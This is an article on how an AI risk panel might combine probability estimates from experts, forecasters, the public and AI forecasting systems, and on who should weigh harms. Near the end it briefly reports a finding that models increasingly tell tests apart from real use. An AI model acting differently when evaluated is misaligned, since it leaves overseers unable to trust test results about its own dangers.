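| Making probabilities add up | 35% less error, but random answers gained as much | Minutes | None |
| Probability training | About 6 to 10% less error | 45 minutes | None |
| Teams | About 5 to 38% less error, for individuals | Months of online discussion | None |
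| Cooke's weights | Beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies | Writing good test questions | Ten or more, with answers known early |
| Select crowds and contribution weights | Largest when skill varies widely | Long record-keeping | About 15 to spot large differences, 100 for small ones |

Cooke's method is the only weighting method here that can be used before any forecasts resolve. An AI panel could use test questions about last year's incident reports or the results of an evaluation due next month. It is unknown whether people who answer those questions well also judge the chance of a catastrophe well. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks.

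## How should an AI risk panel use non-experts?

An AI risk panel should ask the public and affected people to list risks and judge how much each harm matters. It should leave probabilities mainly to subject experts and people with good forecasting records, and report any lay estimates separately. The main official panels on AI don't divide the work this way. Their members are nearly all experts, and they seldom give their own numerical estimates of the risks they describe.

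### Who sits on the official panels?

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and its list of contributors includes no members of the public. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and companies and civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute commented on drafts.

Bengio and colleagues describe four futures for 2030, from a halt in AI progress to systems that match or surpass people at most or all abilities. They call all four plausible and give none a probability, but they quote other people's forecasts. In one pilot study, for example, the median AI forecasting expert saw a 20% chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024, while the median superforecaster saw an 8% chance.

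The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members. The UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Most are AI experts, although one of the two chairs, Maria Ressa, is a journalist. The panel's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) list "inclusive participation" among its principles, which so far has meant including members from many countries and professions. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns of possible catastrophes, but the panel gives no probabilities of its own in the summary or the chapter on gaps in the evidence.

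The EU's panel has 60 experts, who advise the officials enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows members to be experts in fundamental rights or in a field that uses AI, but they can't work for an AI provider. They can send officials a formal warning about a risk, called a qualified alert, if a majority votes for it. The regulation doesn't require them to give probabilities. Industry and civil society have a separate Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission.

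| Body | Members of the public | Probabilities of its own |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | None | None for its four scenarios |
| UN scientific panel | None | None in its summary |
| EU scientific panel | None | Not required |
| Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study | None | Yes, for 24 risks |
| Belgian and Swiss citizens' assemblies | All members | None |

The three official bodies also share members. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members wrote, advised on or reviewed the Safety Report. The overlap is understandable in a young field, but a government that hears the same conclusion from all three should not count it as three independent opinions.

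### Listing the risks

The panel should ask experts and affected people for their own lists of risks before anyone sees a draft. There is fairly firm evidence that non-experts add risks to the list, but only weak evidence that those risks turn out to be serious. Asking them is still reasonable, because screening out a bad suggestion takes a few minutes, while missing a good one may do great harm.

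People affected by AI can notice errors that experts might miss. In one of the UN panel's examples, machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has translated smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who speaks Tigrinya would notice these errors immediately. Experts can find them too, as the researchers who recorded them did, but only if someone who reads the language thinks to check.

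A panel's mandate can also rule out some risks before its members meet. The 2025 Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition covers only risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The UN panel's mandate excludes military AI, so a narrow AI system that picks out military targets could fall outside both. Each panel should publish a list of what it leaves out, so that someone else can cover it.

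The EU panel can already hear from outsiders through public hearings with stakeholders, which the chair can request if at least three members ask. The results go on a Commission website. Hearings would help most at the start of a task, because people who are shown a draft are likely to comment mainly on the risks already in it.

### Turning a risk into a question

Most entries on such a list are too vague to score. "AI could weaken trust in doctors" has no date, measure or threshold. A scoreable version would be "The share of adults who say they trust doctors, in a named annual survey, will fall by at least ten percentage points between 2026 and 2030." Trust could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, like a hospital scandal, so the panel would need a second question about AI's role, such as whether patients who had received an AI diagnosis trusted doctors less than other patients did.

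A panel can also ask how likely each whole scenario is. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups a version of LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. On average, economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Bengio and colleagues could have asked their contributors the same about their four futures. They report little expert consensus on which is most likely, which is a reason to collect probabilities, because these would show how wide the disagreement is.

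A good team for writing forecasting questions would include someone who has written them before, an expert who knows what data exist, and the person who raised the risk, who can tell whether the question still describes the original worry. The support for this is thin, because it comes from examples of bad questions rather than experiments comparing teams. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, gives an example from ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting systems, which asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The answer is easy to check but has little to do with the decisions governments and companies face. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, takes its topics from decision-makers.

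The public should also have a say in the thresholds. Saeri and colleagues, for example, had to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe. Experts can estimate the chance of crossing such a threshold, but they have no special authority to set it.

### Estimating the probabilities

Suppose eight experts put the chance of a serious AI accident at 20%, and 40 lay participants put it at 5%. The plain mean is

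(8 × 20 + 40 × 5) / 48 = 7.5%.

If each group counts equally, the result is (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5%. Both calculations use the same opinions. Suppose also that a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 10%, so the government should buy it under one method of averaging but not the other.

| How the panel combines the answers | Result |
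|---|---|
| Median of all 48 people | 5% |
| Mean, if the panel invites 80 lay participants | 6.4% |
| Mean of all 48 people | 7.5% |
| Mean, if half of the 40 lay participants drop out | 9.3% |
| Equal weight for three groups (experts, patients, workers) | 10% |
| Equal weight for two groups (experts, lay participants) | 12.5% |

In the row with three groups, the organiser has split the same 40 lay people into patients and workers, and both groups say 5%. Equal weighting therefore doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still decides what counts as a group. An organiser who wanted a low number could get one by dividing the lay people into more groups.

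One accident wouldn't show whose forecast was more accurate. The experts' estimate is closer if the real chance is above 12.5%, and the non-experts' estimate is closer if it is below.

The panel should therefore publish both the expert and the non-expert forecasts, with the size of each group and the range of its answers. Bengio and colleagues quoted both, 20% from AI forecasting experts and 8% from superforecasters. The average, 14%, would have hidden the disagreement. The range matters because people in the same group often disagree with each other more than the groups do. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of slow progress between about 17% and 60%.

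Decision-makers still need a single number to act on. Before collecting any answers, the panel should state how it will calculate that number, so that nobody can choose the method after seeing the result. If it has scored test questions, it can use them to weight the answers. If not, the median of the experts and the proven forecasters is a sensible default. The evidence for leaving the general public out of the calculation is moderately strong for technical questions and very unlikely events, where lay forecasts have been poor or have depended heavily on the wording of the question.

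The case for leaving non-experts out is weaker for familiar economic quantities. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The groups' median forecasts of annual US economic growth up to 2030 all lay between 2.4% and 2.5%. Everyone had seen the same historical data, in which growth was about 2.4%, so the agreement may come more from that shared starting point than from equal skill. Even so, including the public would not have made these growth forecasts worse.

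Voting can also hide members' probability estimates. Suppose 25 members of the EU panel think a new model has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and the other 35 think the chance is 5%. If members vote for an alert only when they think the chance is above 10%, the alert fails 25 to 35, although the average estimate is almost 20%. The regulation allows the panel to add steps to its voting procedure, so members could write down a probability before each vote, and the panel could send the figures to officials even when an alert fails.

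### Judging how much each harm matters

Experts and non-experts can agree on what will happen and still want different policies. In the 2026 survey, the public expected 62% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, and economists expected 61%. Yet 57.1% of the public supported a guaranteed government-funded job for any adult who wants one, compared with 13.7% of economists. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month had support from 47.9% of the public and 37.4% of economists. Both groups favored retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation.

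Economists rejected the job guarantee even though, of the six policies in the survey, they expected it to increase the share of people in the workforce the most. Their objections must have concerned something else, such as its cost or whether the jobs would be useful. Those objections partly reflect a difference in values and may partly reflect forecasts that the survey didn't collect. The public may also have expected different side effects. A policy preference therefore combines forecasts and values, and a panel that wants to separate them should ask first what the policy would do, then how good or bad that would be, and finally whether the person supports it.

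Ranking risks also depends on judging how bad each harm would be. Suppose a cyberattack that cuts off a city's power for a week has a 4% chance of happening, and a company's sudden withdrawal of a chatbot, leaving many users in severe distress, has a 30% chance. If the panel considers the power cut ten times as bad, the power cut gets 4 × 10 = 40 points against 30 for the chatbot withdrawal and ranks first. If the panel considers it only five times as bad, it gets 20 points and ranks second. The order changes when the power cut is 7.5 times as bad, and knowledge of neural networks doesn't help anyone decide whether it is more or less than that.

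Randomly chosen members of the public and people affected by the systems should therefore set these weights after seeing the probabilities. This recommendation rests on an argument about who has a right to decide, not on evidence that the public decides better. The survey does show that it matters who sets the weights, since a panel of only economists would have reported that hardly anyone wanted a job guarantee.

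Official panels mostly avoid recommending policies. The UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and Bengio and colleagues make no specific recommendations. But the UN panel chose to concentrate on some of the most pressing risks. To do that, its 40 experts had to judge how bad each risk is, and they did so without the public.

### Would an AI forecaster be a better addition?

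An organiser with a limited budget could run an AI forecasting system instead of inviting more people. ForecastBench scores AI systems on the probabilities they give for future events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions, but the institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

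Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters' scores date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. In that round, superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally forecast and update in teams. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism of the method is fair. It also cites professional forecasters' large leads over AI in Metaculus tournaments, but in the summer 2026 results the gap was insignificant.

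People and machines also answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores can't be compared. On market questions, the institute corrects for this by subtracting the market's error from each forecaster's. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used that correction to measure how much forecasters add to the market price they see in the question, which is more useful for a risk panel to know. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

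The institute's own basic models did much better when they saw the market price. On a scale where 50 is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The top systems would presumably do better without a price because they have search tools that these models lacked, but the published comparison doesn't show by how much. Few of the harms on an AI risk panel's list will have a market price to start from.

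AI systems look stronger on the database questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's early leaderboard. Some of a panel's questions are like this, such as how many AI incidents a database will record next quarter. An AI system could also answer hundreds of them every week, which would soon give it the long track record that human panels lack.

An AI system is more likely to improve the panel's average forecast if its errors differ from the experts' errors. If ten experts' errors have a typical size of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, their average has an expected squared error of 0.55, and adding an eleventh similar expert lowers it only to 0.545. Adding instead an AI system that is as accurate as one expert, with about a quarter of the weight, lowers it to 0.48 if the system's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each expert's. If that correlation is 0.6,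 the best weight for the system is zero. A high correlation is plausible because language models learn from what experts have written, but ForecastBench doesn't measure it. Adding several models trained on similar text may be little better than adding one.

Forecasts from commercial AI models also create a conflict of interest, because the model's provider may be the company under assessment. The EU bars employees of AI providers from its panel, but a commercial model is itself a provider's product. Using models from several companies would reduce the problem. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good record on test questions may not carry over to a question about the model's own dangers.

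For short-range questions with good data, an AI forecaster is probably a better addition than another expert or forty lay participants, and the panel should report its forecasts separately. It is a poor replacement for people with firsthand knowledge, such as a nurse who has seen a mistranslation. It also should not be used to decide how much a harm matters to the people who would suffer it.

### Would the public trust the result?

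If experts and forecasters produce the main estimate, people may doubt a number they had no part in producing. Citizens who helped produce it might defend it to others, and a government may find it hard to impose a costly precaution based on eight experts' opinions. This is a reasonable objection to leaving citizens out of the main estimate, though there is little direct evidence on how much trust a panel would lose by doing so.

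Pooling everyone's answers is a poor way to win that trust. In the headcount example, 40 lay participants lowered the estimate from 20% to 7.5%. If the accident then happened, the public would learn that its own representatives had helped the government underestimate the risk. If the organiser had instead given the lay participants' answers almost no weight, their presence would have been for show, and people would resent that too once they found out.

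If the panel publishes separate figures, a minister who doesn't want to pay for the precaution can quote the public's 5% and ignore the experts' 20%. This is another reason to announce in advance which figure the decision will use. The panel should also explain the gap. If lay participants gave a low number because they had never heard of a particular kind of accident, readers need to know. If they doubted that the company would really use the system as described, the experts may need to revise their own estimate.

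People also judge a panel by how its members were chosen. The Inquirer reports that a spokesperson for the Trump administration criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose its panel, even though three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates. The EU has stricter rules on openness and must publish its panel members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, as well as who took part in any hearing. A panel could publish all of this without giving lay participants a say in the estimate. It could still give them real power by letting them add risks that the experts must answer in writing and set the weights that decide which harms come first.
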